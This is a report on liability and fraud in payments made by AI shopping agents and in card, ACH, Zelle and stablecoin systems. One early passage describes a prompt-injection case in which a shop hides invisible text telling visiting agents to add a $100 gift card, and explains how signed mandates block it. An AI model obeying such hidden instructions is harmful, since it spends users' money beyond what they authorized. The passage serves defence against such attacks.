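| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent | Records what the user allowed | Evidence, with no rule on who pays |
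| American Express's promise | Covers errors by registered agents | Promise to cardholders, with conditions and exclusions |
| EMVCo's task force | Studies changes to shared specifications | No obligations yet |

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the shopper with the Visa card wants another pair of shoes. She tells her agent to buy black leather shoes in size 7 by Friday for no more than $120.

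The agent's provider first turns her request into a mandate, a record of what the agent may do. The price limit and the deadline are easy to store as a number and a date. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which works with different kinds of payment, has two mandates, one recording what the user intends and the other recording the particular basket of goods. Each is digitally signed with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If anyone later changes the limit from $120 to $1,200, the signature no longer matches.

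Signed mandates also help against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page. A dishonest shop might use invisible text to tell visiting agents to add a $100 gift card to the basket. The user's mandate would not cover the gift card, so a system that compares the basket with the mandate can stop the purchase.

When the agent reaches the shoe shop's website, it has to identify itself. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, it sends three pieces of signed information, according to FBT Gibbons. The first proves that Visa has approved the agent, the second connects the agent to a customer the shop may already know, and the third protects the payment details from alteration.

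The payment details contain a token in place of her card number. Visa ties the tokens in its OpenAI partnership to particular agents and uses. A separate protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe restricts a token to one merchant and one basket total. If the shoes cost $100, a thief could not spend that token at another shop or on a $300 coat. The AI model never handles the real card number, so it cannot be tricked into revealing the number.

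The shop checks the agent's signature and decides whether to let it buy. Cloudflare and Akamai, which many websites use to filter traffic, can do much of this work for the shop. A valid signature shows that the agent is recognized, but the shop can still turn it away.

If the shop accepts, the token goes to the issuer much as a card number would, and the issuer decides whether to approve the $100. In June 2026, Visa announced that its tokens would carry more information about the type of payment and who is making it, along with a signal based on the token's past use. The added information should help the issuer tell a legitimate agent from a thief's software.

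In Europe, the issuer must also meet legal requirements for strong customer authentication. Every purchase in Visa's July programme used a passkey, which lets the cardholder prove her identity with, for example, her phone's fingerprint reader. Visa links the payment to that proof and to her instruction, so the agent does not need to handle a one-time code.

Now suppose the agent misread the listing and bought a men's size 7, which is too large for her. The agent was genuine, the price was below $120 and the account had enough money, so the purchase passed every check. An issuer may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorized, a weakness that speakers discussed at a banking conference in November, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

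### A flight with an impossible connection

Goodwin gives a harder example, in which an agent books a trip that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. Suppose a traveller asks for a flight home from Lisbon to Denver for under $700, and the agent buys two separate tickets through Newark for $450 and $190. She misses the second flight and pays $350 for a new seat. If the agent had bought a single ticket, the airline would usually have rebooked her, but the second airline owes her nothing for arriving late on another airline's flight.

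She might have avoided the loss by checking the itinerary right away. US rules generally let passengers cancel without a penalty within 24 hours of booking if they booked directly with the airline at least a week before departure. But she used an agent to avoid studying itineraries. Suppose she noticed the problem only in Newark.

If she paid by debit card, Regulation E gives her little help. According to Goodwin, a payment counts as authorized when the customer gave the agent her credentials, even if the agent exceeded what she intended. The same rule left the mother with no claim when her son overspent on her debit card. FBT Gibbons reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion about an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. The regulation has no separate category for a payment that the customer permitted in general but would have refused if asked.

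She could tell her bank that the agent is no longer authorized, which would protect her against later payments but would not get the $190 back.

A credit card gives her more room to argue. The agent probably had at least apparent authority, so the payment is not unauthorized under Regulation Z either. However, Regulation Z also lets her dispute charges for goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. She would have a good complaint if the plane had never left, but the second airline offered exactly the flight it had sold.

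Goodwin expects some disappointed customers to claim a delivery failure anyway. If the issuer accepts the claim, the airline is likely to lose $190 even though it did nothing wrong. The traveller would still have to pay the rest of the $350 for her new seat, because a card dispute can recover only the price of the disputed purchase.

She has a stronger case if the agent's provider sold her the tickets in its own name, as some online travel agencies do. The provider would then be the merchant, and she could argue that it had failed to supply a usable trip. Usually, though, the provider passes her order to the airlines, so a dispute over the ticket does not reach the firm whose software made the mistake.

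Visa's agent rule also makes the traveller responsible, since it treats her as if she had booked the flight herself. The rule would help her more if she had told the agent to allow at least two hours between flights, because the provider would then have failed to enforce a control that matched her instruction. The provider's records might prove this. Visa could penalize the provider, but the penalty would not compensate her. She would still need to bring a claim against the provider for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority.

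With American Express, the result depends first on whether the agent was registered. If it was, American Express would have to decide whether booking a one-hour connection is an "error" when it broke no instruction. An agent that spends $900 after being told to stay under $700 has clearly made an error, but the one-hour connection counts as one only if a promise to cover mistakes includes poor judgment. If American Express read the promise narrowly, the traveller would have to pay.

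Her remaining claim is against the provider. The payment statutes do not settle it, so Goodwin expects courts to apply general legal principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted the request and what records remain. The user could argue that any request for a flight implies that the passenger must be able to make the trip. That is a good argument, but few people would hire a lawyer for a $350 claim.

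The provider could have prevented this loss most easily. One check on connection times would protect all its users, whereas each traveller would have to learn the rules for each airport. Neither airline could see the other ticket. Yet under the debit-card rules and Visa's rule, the traveller bears the loss unless she sues.

People disagree about whether to change this. A New York enforcement attorney argued at the November conference that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS). Meanwhile, Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for how their agents behave with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). At a House hearing on 2 December, members of Congress asked who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority, and the payments company FIS urged them to look to existing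 payment rules (PYMNTS, *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings*, 2026).

If providers had to pay whenever a user was unhappy, a traveller who changed her mind could claim that she had always wanted a longer connection, and the provider would struggle to prove otherwise. A narrower rule would avoid much of this problem. Airlines and airports already set minimum connection times, so a network could make the provider pay if its agent books a shorter connection without the user's explicit approval. As with the chip-card liability shift, anyone could check whether the provider had taken the required precaution.

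Goodwin's account suggests that bargaining power will matter at least as much as prevention. Large merchants can write contracts that make the agent platform bear the losses from disputed purchases, but small merchants usually cannot. An independent hotel may therefore absorb a loss that an international chain would pass to the platform, even if the same agent made the same mistake at both.

Businesses that use agents to send wire transfers have weaker protection than consumers. State commercial law lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment even if it didn't authorize it. If a company's agent wires $40,000 to the wrong supplier, the company will usually have to recover the money from that supplier.

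### Paying without a card

Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay in stablecoins without using the card networks. It is named after 402, "Payment Required", one of the numbered codes that websites use to answer requests, like 404 for a missing page. The 402 code had been reserved for decades without a standard use.

Suppose an agent needs a share price from a website that charges one cent for it. The agent requests the page, and the website returns code 402 with its payment terms. The agent signs a one-cent stablecoin payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The website verifies the payment, collects it and sends the share price. The agent needs no card and no account with the website, and no person has to approve the payment.

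A card would be impractical for a one-cent sale. If a processor charged a fixed fee of 30 cents, the website would lose 29 cents before any other costs. x402 also appeals to merchants because customers cannot reverse their payments. A shop that sells downloads and faces many false disputes might offer a discount to agents that pay this way.

The same feature would be a disadvantage for the traveller. If her agent had bought the second ticket through x402, she would have no issuer to complain to and no right to a chargeback. The airline could refund her, but the payment system would not require it to. Verified mandates and registration with Visa would not matter either, because Visa's rules do not apply to the payment. A provider that Visa had expelled could keep buying from any merchant that accepts stablecoins.

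Many stablecoin issuers can freeze their tokens, but FBT Gibbons notes that they usually do so only at the request of a court or the authorities. A stablecoin issuer could in principle punish dishonest merchants as a card network does, but it would first need rules on who may ask for a reversal and what they must prove. US law does not currently supply such rules. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to hold reserves and redeem their tokens, but does not give buyers a right to dispute a purchase. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in January 2025 to apply Regulation E to some stablecoin accounts, then withdrew the proposal that May.

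The card networks are also developing products for machine-to-machine and stablecoin payments. Mastercard has a programme for machine-to-machine payments called Agent Pay for Machines. Visa has demonstrated a tool that lets a software agent pay for digital services with a card token, and it supports more than 160 programmes, live or in development, for cards that spend stablecoin balances. When a customer uses such a card at a shop, the purchase runs through Visa, so Visa's dispute rules should apply even though the customer is spending stablecoins. Agents' purchases will fall outside the card networks' rules when merchants accept stablecoins directly, which is most likely for data and computing services that cost a few cents.

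### How much agents buy, and how often it goes wrong

Agents have begun to make real purchases, but the networks publish very little about how many. Visa (2026) announced on 2 July that agents were buying from independent European merchants and named 31 issuers that had completed such purchases. It named only four merchants, including the travel company lastminute.com, whose chief executive called it "early days". Visa gave no number or value for the transactions, and its count of AI partners measures participation rather than sales.

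OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, which let people buy goods inside ChatGPT, in March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership three months later, they did not yet know exactly what it would look like for users, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026).

Many shoppers are unwilling to give an agent full control. Sataua reports that only 7% of fashion shoppers surveyed in the United States and Britain would let an AI assistant buy without their approval under conditions set in advance. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned the survey. The results may not apply to printer paper and other dull purchases, which people may be more willing to delegate.

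Their caution has some basis. In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who has not explained everything she needs. A model had to find out her requirements and buy nothing if no product met them. The models failed 42.8% of their attempts overall, with failure rates ranging from 17.8% for the best models to 71.1% for the worst. The traveller's agent made a similar mistake when it didn't find out that she needed time to collect her bags.

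These failure rates do not predict dispute rates, because Visa chose difficult tasks and many customers keep mediocre purchases. But if only one in ten failed purchases led to a dispute, an agent that failed 17.8% of the time would have a dispute rate of about 1.8%, above Visa's 1.5% threshold for merchants.

Nobody outside the networks can check whether agents come close to that rate. Neither Visa nor Mastercard had a public dispute code for agent purchases in the guides TinyFish examined, so a complaint about an agent goes into an existing category such as fraud or undelivered goods. The industry also has not agreed on how to recognize these payments. Participants at a U.S. Payments Forum conference in March raised that problem and the question of who is responsible when a purchase goes wrong, according to Digital Transactions (2026).

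Visa could collect much better dispute figures without adding a dispute code. Its tokens identify the agent that made each payment, so it could calculate a dispute ratio for every registered provider. Neither Goodwin nor FBT Gibbons describes a limit on this ratio in Visa's rules, and Visa has published no dispute rates by provider.

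## The networks' record on fraud

Card fraud is a small share of card spending, and the worldwide rate has fallen gradually for several years. But at larger US banks, debit-card fraud has more than doubled as a share of spending since 2011, and merchants and cardholders bore almost all of the increase. The usual statistics leave out most scams in which the victim approves the payment.

### Losses per $100

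Issuers, merchants and payment processors lost $33.41 billion to card fraud worldwide in 2024, or 6.43 cents per $100 of card volume, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) from the Nilson Report, a trade publication that surveys banks and processors. The rate was about 5.7 cents in 2014 and passed 7 cents in 2016 before it began to fall. Total losses have hardly changed since 2022, when they were $33.45 billion, according to the publication's *Payment Card Fraud Losses Approach $34 Billion* (2025). The Nilson Report expects the rate to have fallen again in 2025, but its *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* mentions AI agents that buy for cardholders as a new factor.

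The United States had 26% of the world's card volume in 2024 and 42% of the fraud losses. US losses were about 10.2 cents per $100 of volume, twice the rate in the rest of the world. Nilson attributes part of the gap to Americans' heavy use of online shops, where stolen card numbers are easiest to use.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* reports fraud losses of 17.6 cents per $100 in 2023 on debit and prepaid cards from banks with at least $10 billion in assets, up from 7.8 cents in 2011. Nearly all of that rise came before 2021. This rate is not directly comparable with Nilson's because it includes cardholders' losses, which Nilson's definition leaves out, and excludes credit cards.

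| Payments | Year | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| All cards, worldwide | 2024 | 6.43 cents per $100 |
| All cards, United States | 2024 | About 10.2 cents per $100 |
| Debit and prepaid cards, larger US banks | 2023 | 17.6 cents per $100 |
| Cards issued in the European Economic Area | 2024 | 3.3 cents per €100 |
| ACH | 2015 | About 0.08 cents per $100 |

The European figure comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which credit it partly to the law requiring strong customer authentication. Fraud on European cards was 17 times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where that law may not apply, than on domestic payments.

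The law probably explains less of that gap than it seems to, because foreign purchases are evidently riskier for other reasons too. Australia has no such statute, yet the fraud rate on its residents' purchases from overseas websites is more than ten times the rate on domestic online purchases, according to the *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* from AusPayNet, the country's payments industry body. Those overseas purchases made up 3% of Australian card spending but accounted for 52% of card fraud.

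ACH's fraud rate per dollar is low partly because ACH carries so many large business payments, so it is fairer to compare the share of payments. Nacha put unauthorized returns at about 0.03% of debits in 2013, far below its limit of 0.5%. In 2023, 0.12% of debit-card payments were fraudulent on the networks that traditionally relied on signatures, and 0.03% on those that traditionally relied on PINs. Most ACH debits are also regular bills from companies that already know the customer, which gives thieves fewer opportunities than an online shop does.

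### Who bore the losses

The Federal Reserve also asks the larger banks who paid for debit-card fraud. Multiplying each group's share of the losses by the overall fraud-loss rate gives that group's loss per $100 of spending.

| Who paid | Share, 2011 | Share, 2023 | Loss per $100, 2011 | Loss per $100, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | 4.7 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | 3.0 cents | 8.8 cents |
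| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | 0.1 cents | 3.8 cents |

Issuers' losses barely changed in twelve years, while merchants' losses nearly tripled. In *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, the Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group, concludes that the networks have pushed these costs onto its members.

The Federal Reserve attributes merchants' growing share of fraud losses to a shift toward payments made without the card present. These grew from 9.6% of debit payments in 2009 to 34.4% in 2023, and merchants bear about 65% of the fraud losses on them. That percentage fell slightly after 2011, so the networks didn't need to rewrite their rules against merchants for merchants' overall share to rise.

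The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain, because the networks promise zero liability. Prepaid cards account for some of the rise. Fraud on them cost $3.13 per $100 in 2023, cardholders bore more than half of that, and Visa's promise excludes some of these cards. But cardholders' share of losses rose for every type of fraud, including counterfeit cards, and the Federal Reserve does not say why banks refunded less.

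European customers bore 38% of card-fraud losses in 2024. Customers in Hungary, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia bore more than 70%, while in Ireland the banks bore over 80%. The EBA and ECB suspect that some countries interpret "authorised" and "gross negligence" in ways that favour the banks.

### What the rates leave out

According to Chain Store Age, Visa says in a report that scams are the largest category of consumer payment fraud and identifies nearly $1 billion in scam-related activity in the second half of 2025. Many victims approve these payments themselves, so measures of unauthorized payments exclude them. British banks count such approved payments separately, and they made up 48% of payment-fraud losses in Britain in the first half of 2026.

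Fraud rates also exclude honest purchases that a bank declines. Suppose an issuer blocks $1 million of suspicious purchases and a fifth of that amount is fraudulent. Its fraud losses fall by up to $200,000, but shops may lose $800,000 in honest sales. Adyen, which sells fraud-screening tools, found that half of merchants report such false declines, according to American Banker. That figure doesn't measure how many sales they lose.

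US debit card issuers also spent about as much on preventing fraud as they lost to it. In 2023, prevention made up about a fifth of what the biggest issuers spent on running their debit cards, or roughly 2.6 cents a payment if their total costs were near the average. Issuers' own fraud losses came to about 2.3 cents on a typical $46 payment.

Some of the fraud counts are unreliable. Thirteen European countries reported no direct-debit fraud in 2024, probably because banks refund most disputed debits without checking for fraud. ACH statistics can instead overstate fraud. UMACHA, a regional payments association, warns of friendly fraud in ACH too, which inflates the return rate.

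### Zelle

Zelle is a service inside US banking apps that sends money to anyone with a registered phone number or email address, usually within minutes. Seven large banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, own Early Warning Services, the company that runs it. Zelle is a useful test because these banks write the rules and also hold many of the accounts that send and receive the money.

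If a scammer posing as a bank's fraud department persuades a customer to send $2,000 to a "safe" account, Regulation E usually gives the customer no right to a refund, because he approved the payment. The scammer then withdraws the money from that account, which is at another bank. Neither bank loses anything unless a network rule requires it to cover the loss.

Zelle says its rules go beyond federal law by requiring banks to reimburse confirmed fraud and, since 2023, "eligible" imposter scams. The imposter rule could help a customer tricked by someone posing as their bank, but not one who paid a stranger for a puppy that didn't exist. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had reimbursed only 38% of the Zelle payments that customers disputed as unauthorized in 2023, down from 62% in 2019.

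In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning Services and the same three banks, alleging that the banks' customers had lost more than $870 million over seven years. The bureau said scammers caught by one bank could register again through another because the banks did not share what they knew. Card acquirers have had a shared blacklist for decades, though it has faults. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, after a change of administration and before any court had ruled on the evidence, on terms that prevent it from suing again over the same claims.

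New York's attorney general, Letitia James, separately sued Early Warning Services alone in August 2025. She alleges that scammers stole over $1 billion through Zelle between 2017 and 2023 (Our Time Press, *Attorney General James Sues Company Behind Zelle for Enabling Widespread Fraud*). According to the complaint, the banks rushed Zelle out in 2017 to compete with Venmo and PayPal (JURIST, *New York AG brings corporate fraud charges against payment platform Zelle*). James also alleges that the company developed basic safeguards in 2019 but did not adopt them until 2023. Her office says the company failed to "enforce any meaningful anti-fraud rules on its partner banks" (Newsday).

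On 20 July 2026 a New York judge let most of the case proceed, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog. Early Warning Services had argued that it merely operates a network and cannot be held responsible for other people's crimes. The judge held that the complaint described misconduct by the company itself, in how it designed, monitored and advertised Zelle. At this stage she had to assume the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish any of them. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026) reports that the company plans to appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that New York filed much of the complaint under seal. This makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge.

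Zelle argues that scams begin elsewhere, that liability could mean higher fees, and that more than 99.95% of its payments go through without reported fraud, according to The Star's *New York sues Zelle* (2025). Zelle handled about 3.6 billion payments in 2024, so the remaining 0.05% could be as many as 1.8 million. But it carried roughly $2.6 trillion from 2017 to 2023, so the $1 billion in thefts that New York alleges would be about 4 cents per $100, less than half the US rate for cards. Even if the true total is twice that, Zelle would look no worse than cards on this measure, though its victims have had a much weaker claim to their money than cardholders have.

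A Zelle spokesman also told Newsday that James's approach would give criminals "guaranteed payouts" and encourage more scams. Refunds could make people less careful, and a dishonest customer could pay an accomplice and then claim to be a victim. These are reasonable objections to refunding everyone, but they do not explain a four-year delay in adopting basic safeguards, if New York can prove that it happened.

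A survey in PYMNTS's *42% of Scam Victims Who Report to Banks Recover Every Dollar* (2026) found that scam victims who reported to their banks had a recovery rate 22 percentage points higher than those who reported elsewhere. People with better claims may be more likely to go to their bank, so reporting there may not explain the whole difference.

### Britain makes the banks pay

In October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator began requiring banks to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses that pay by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally has five business days to pay. It can deduct up to £100 and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

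The bank that received the money must repay half of the refund. This gives it a reason to check new customers more carefully and to look for accounts that stolen money passes through. A rule aimed only at the victim's bank would not give the receiving bank that reason.

Victims recovered 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), citing the banks' trade association, UK Finance. The share was already 62% in 2023, when many banks followed a voluntary code. The comparison understates the effect of the new rule, because UK Finance also counts international payments and larger companies, which the rule doesn't cover. The regulator's early figures showed banks returning close to 90% of the money in claims covered by the rule.

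The rule has not reduced the number of scams. Banks recorded 138,345 cases in the first half of 2026, 25% more than a year earlier, and losses rose 22% to £316 million. Incidents of unauthorized fraud, which British banks have long had to refund in nearly all cases, fell 17%, and losses from it fell 2%.

Zelle's supporters could cite the rise as evidence that refunds encourage scams. Victims may also be reporting more scams, since someone who loses £80 on fake concert tickets now has more reason to tell the bank. Purchase scams made up 69% of cases but cost only about £690 each. Increased reporting can't easily explain the whole rise, though, because investment scams alone cost £126.3 million, and few people would have kept quiet about losing large sums to them before the rule. Nobody knows how many scams there would have been without the rule.

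Banks also don't control where most scams start. Online platforms were the source of 58% of cases and phone networks the source of 16%, and each accounted for a third of the losses. A bank that refunds the buyer of fake tickets cannot remove the seller's advertisement, and the platform that ran it owes nothing under the scheme. UK Finance wants platforms to verify sellers, and it wants technology companies to help pay for fraud prevention. Its members would save money, but the proposal would also put some of the cost on companies that can stop a scam before the victim reaches the bank.

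### Processors that kept fraudulent merchants

Several FTC cases show how card scams continue after warning signs appear. I Works, a Utah company, offered "risk-free" trials and then charged people for memberships they had not knowingly ordered. Its chargebacks were high enough to put it in the card networks' monitoring programmes, and banks closed its accounts. The FTC alleged that CardFlex, the processor that later became Cliq, then helped I Works open 293 merchant accounts in the names of about 30 shell companies. I Works ran more than $26 million in charges through them.

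The networks identified a bad merchant by monitoring its chargebacks, but they did not recognize the same merchant under 30 new names. The processor could have told them, but it was earning fees on the sales.

First Data, then one of the largest US processors, agreed in 2020 to pay $40 million over a similar failure one step up the chain. The FTC alleged that Chi "Vincent" Ko, whose company brought merchants to First Data, had opened hundreds of accounts for scams under false names. First Data allegedly ignored warnings from banks, its own employees and others, and later hired Ko as an executive. In 2024 the processor BlueSnap agreed to pay $10 million after the FTC accused it of continuing to serve an alleged debt-relief scam despite high chargebacks.

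These cases show that a sponsor's liability is a weak deterrent as long as the fraudulent merchant can cover its own chargebacks. They can't show how often the networks' monitoring fails, because scams that acquirers stop early don't lead to lawsuits.

### Do networks fight only the fraud they pay for?

A simple explanation is that networks control fraud well when their members bear the loss and poorly when outsiders do. US debit cards fit this closely, since issuers' losses stayed near 5 cents per $100 while everyone else's rose sharply. Zelle also fits, if New York's account is right. The banks adopted the safeguards only after Congress and the federal bureau pressured them, and until then customers bore most of the losses from scams.

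Differences among types of debit card also fit this pattern, but they are weaker evidence. On the networks that traditionally used PINs, issuers bore the largest share of losses and fraud was 6.7 cents per $100. On prepaid cards, where cardholders bore most of the loss, it was nearly fifty times higher. PINs may explain part of the gap, because they stop many thieves no matter who is liable, and nearly three-quarters of prepaid fraud involved lost or stolen cards.

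European bank transfers fit the explanation less well. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on them in 2024, yet fraud was only about 0.001% of their value. Large business transfers lower that percentage, but transfers also had less fraud than cards when the EBA and ECB counted payments instead of euros. The growth in fraud fits the explanation better. Fraud on transfers grew 24% in 2024, compared with 4% for cards, and criminals who manipulated the payer accounted for more than half of the fraud on transfers.

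Britain is the most direct test, because the regulator moved the loss from customers to banks and scams still increased. Liability gives a bank a reason to act, but the bank can prevent only the fraud it can detect or block. US issuers could fight counterfeiting by putting chips in their cards, whereas a British bank often sees nothing unusual until the scammer has convinced its customer. A bank that had to refund every mistake by an AI agent would be in a similar position, unless it could inspect the agent's records or make the agent's provider share the cost.

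## Who writes the rules and who can bend them

A rule that made agent providers share the cost of their agents' mistakes would need approval from management at Visa or Mastercard, or from a vote of the members at Nacha.

### How a rule is made

Visa can change its rules at any time, and the rules give no rights to third parties such as merchants (section 1.1.1.6 of the 2024 edition). Visa notifies member banks of changes, sometimes at short notice. On 8 September 2022, it told them that privacy rules then limited to Europe would apply in Canada, Asia and several other regions from 15 October (*Regional Expansion of Personal Data Protection and Privacy Rules and Data Framework*). Merchants and cardholders get no vote on changes, and merchants learn about them from their acquirers or from a digest on Visa's website.

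Mastercard likewise has the sole right to interpret and enforce its standards (Rule 2.1). When it resolves a dispute between members, it can depart from its own procedures if it considers the circumstances extraordinary, and nobody can appeal that choice.

Both networks also grant exceptions. A bank that cannot comply with one of Visa's rules can request a waiver, which Visa may grant on conditions and later revoke. Other banks cannot treat the waiver as a precedent, and the rule on waivers does not require Visa to publish them. An outsider who reads the rulebook therefore cannot tell which rules a particular bank has to follow.

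Nacha's process is more open. According to Nacha's *How the ACH Rules Are Made*, a committee first reviews each idea. Most of its members come from banks, credit unions and public bodies, but it also includes users of the system, such as a payroll firm or a university. Anyone may comment on the resulting proposal before Nacha's members vote.

Those voters are financial institutions and regional payments associations. Nacha's *Influence the Future of the ACH Network* (2025) lists 38 financial institutions as direct members, out of roughly 10,000 in the country. Most of the others are represented only by their regional association.

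The process can be fast when nobody objects. In May 2026 Nacha proposed letting the US Treasury's payments bureau use its directory of bank contacts and asked for comments by 12 June, according to America's Credit Unions' *Nacha seeks feedback on operating rule proposals* (2026). By 27 July the members had approved the change and it was in force (Nacha, 2026).

When banks owned Visa and Mastercard, they chose the directors. After Mastercard went public in 2006 and Visa in 2008, independent directors held most of the board seats, and the banks' remaining shares carried little voting power. Banks now influence the rules mainly as customers who can move their cards to a rival network. The change gave merchants no vote on the rules, since shareholders elect directors but do not vote on the rulebook.

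### Capture by members and by the network itself

Capture usually means that a public regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates. In a private network, it can mean that someone repeatedly steers the rules toward their own interests at the expense of people who rely on those rules. Member banks, the network's management, and outsiders such as governments and campaigners can all do this.

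Nacha's August 2012 vote on faster payments shows the power of its members. Nacha's staff had proposed settling payments submitted by 2 p.m. at about 5 p.m. the same day, instead of the next business day or later. American Banker's *How Big Banks Killed a Plan to Speed Up Money Transfers* reports that the plan failed even though a majority of the 48 members voted for it.

A proposal could pass with the approval of 75% of the members, or with two-thirds of a vote weighted by payment volume for banks and by number of institutions for regional associations. With 48 members, 13 could block the first route, and members with just over a third of the weight could block the second. Nacha would not disclose the weighting formula. The ballot was secret, and of the four largest banks, only Citigroup disclosed its vote to American Banker, saying it had opposed the proposal.

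The opponents had some reasonable objections, including the cost and the shorter time to catch fraud. But same-day ACH would also have competed with wire transfers, for which banks charge much more. An official at the American Bankers Association acknowledged that some banks worried about losing that income.

A revised plan passed almost unanimously in 2015. It added a second daily deadline, which helped West Coast banks, according to American Banker's *Why Banks Are Finally Embracing Same-Day Payments*. It also required the originating bank to pay the receiving bank a fee for each same-day payment. The Federal Reserve objected in *Board of Governors Responds to NACHA Same Day ACH Request for Comment* (2015) that the proposed fee partly covered profits banks would lose on wires, and that the businesses likely to pay it had no direct voice in the vote. Nacha cut the fee from 8.2 cents to 5.2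 cents before the ballot.

The Federal Reserve had unusual leverage because it is one of the two ACH operators. Under the ballot, the rule would be suspended automatically unless the Fed supported it by 23 September, an arrangement ABA Banking Journal (2015) called a "de facto pocket veto". Capture by members delayed a useful service by nearly three years, and the Fed, a public body with a veto, helped make the eventual version cheaper.

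It is easier to see in the card rulebooks how a network's rules can serve its own commercial interest. Mastercard's Rule 5.12.1, which has regional exceptions, forbids merchants to discourage the use of its cards in favour of another brand. That protects Mastercard's sales but does nothing to stop fraud. Setting fees and excluding rivals raise the same problem and have led to decades of antitrust litigation.

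### WikiLeaks

WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, publicly urged companies to stop serving WikiLeaks. PayPal cut it off within a week, and Mastercard and Visa had followed by 7 December. Mastercard cited its rule against facilitating illegal activity. Visa said it was suspending payments while it investigated whether WikiLeaks had broken its rules.

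The suspension continued even though no court had found the publication illegal and the US Treasury had said in January 2011 that it lacked the evidence to put WikiLeaks on its sanctions list. An Icelandic acquirer, Valitor, opened a new channel for donations that July and soon closed it. DataCell, the company that collected the donations, sued for breach of contract, and Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in its favour in April 2013.

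Ownership seems to have made little difference. European banks still owned Visa Europe in 2010, while Mastercard had been a public company for four years, yet both stopped the donations in the same week.

### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that handled payments for fraudulent merchants. It sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and processors. The department relied on a 1989 banking-fraud statute rather than a network's rule, but its evidence included return rates, which Nacha also monitors. In the first settlement, in January 2014, Four Oaks Bank of North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored high return rates and other signs of fraud.

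Republicans on the House oversight committee accused the Justice Department of trying to cut off lawful businesses, especially payday lenders. They also pointed out that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had listed gun sellers and pornography alongside Ponzi schemes as "high-risk" trades. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014. A year later the Justice Department's ethics office concluded that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. The department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

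The government pressured banks and processors here, so neither Visa nor Mastercard had a decision to defend. Network rules also didn't prohibit a bank from dropping every payday lender to avoid a subpoena.

### Pornhub and the claims against Visa

On 4 December 2020 Nicholas Kristof, a *New York Times* columnist, described videos of child sexual abuse and rape on Pornhub. Campaign groups had been pressing for months for the card networks to act. Six days later, Mastercard ended card payments on the site, saying its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content there. Visa suspended payments while it investigated. Pornhub then removed all videos uploaded by unverified users, about 10 million videos.

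In *Fleites v. MindGeek*, filed in 2021, Serena Fleites and 33 other women sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek. Fleites alleged that Pornhub had hosted a sexual video of her at age 13, and that Visa had continued to process MindGeek's payments despite knowing the site hosted such material. In July 2022 a federal judge in California allowed some of the claims against Visa to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

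Visa called the ruling disappointing, said it did not tolerate illegal activity on its network, and maintained that it was the wrong defendant. But a few days later it suspended payments to MindGeek's advertising business, citing new uncertainty after the ruling. Until then, advertisers had been able to pay by card, even though Visa had stopped payments on Pornhub itself more than a year and a half earlier.

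Mastercard tightened its rules for all adult sites in October 2021. Sites had to verify the age and identity of everyone shown, review content before publication, and resolve complaints about illegal or nonconsensual material within seven business days. They also had to let people request the removal of content that depicted them, which gave a right to people who were neither cardholders nor merchants. In 2023, the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the FTC that the rules were driving lawful sex workers offline.

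### Steam and itch.io

In 2025 the Australian campaign group Collective Shout wrote to executives at PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other companies about games that depict rape, incest and child sexual abuse, according to *Mastercard denies pressuring game platforms, Valve tells a different story*. In July Valve removed some adult games from its game shop, Steam, and banned content that broke its payment companies' rules. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Steam blamed the change on processors and financial institutions. A smaller shop, itch.io, then hid more than 20,000 titles from its listings, according to Notebookcheck.

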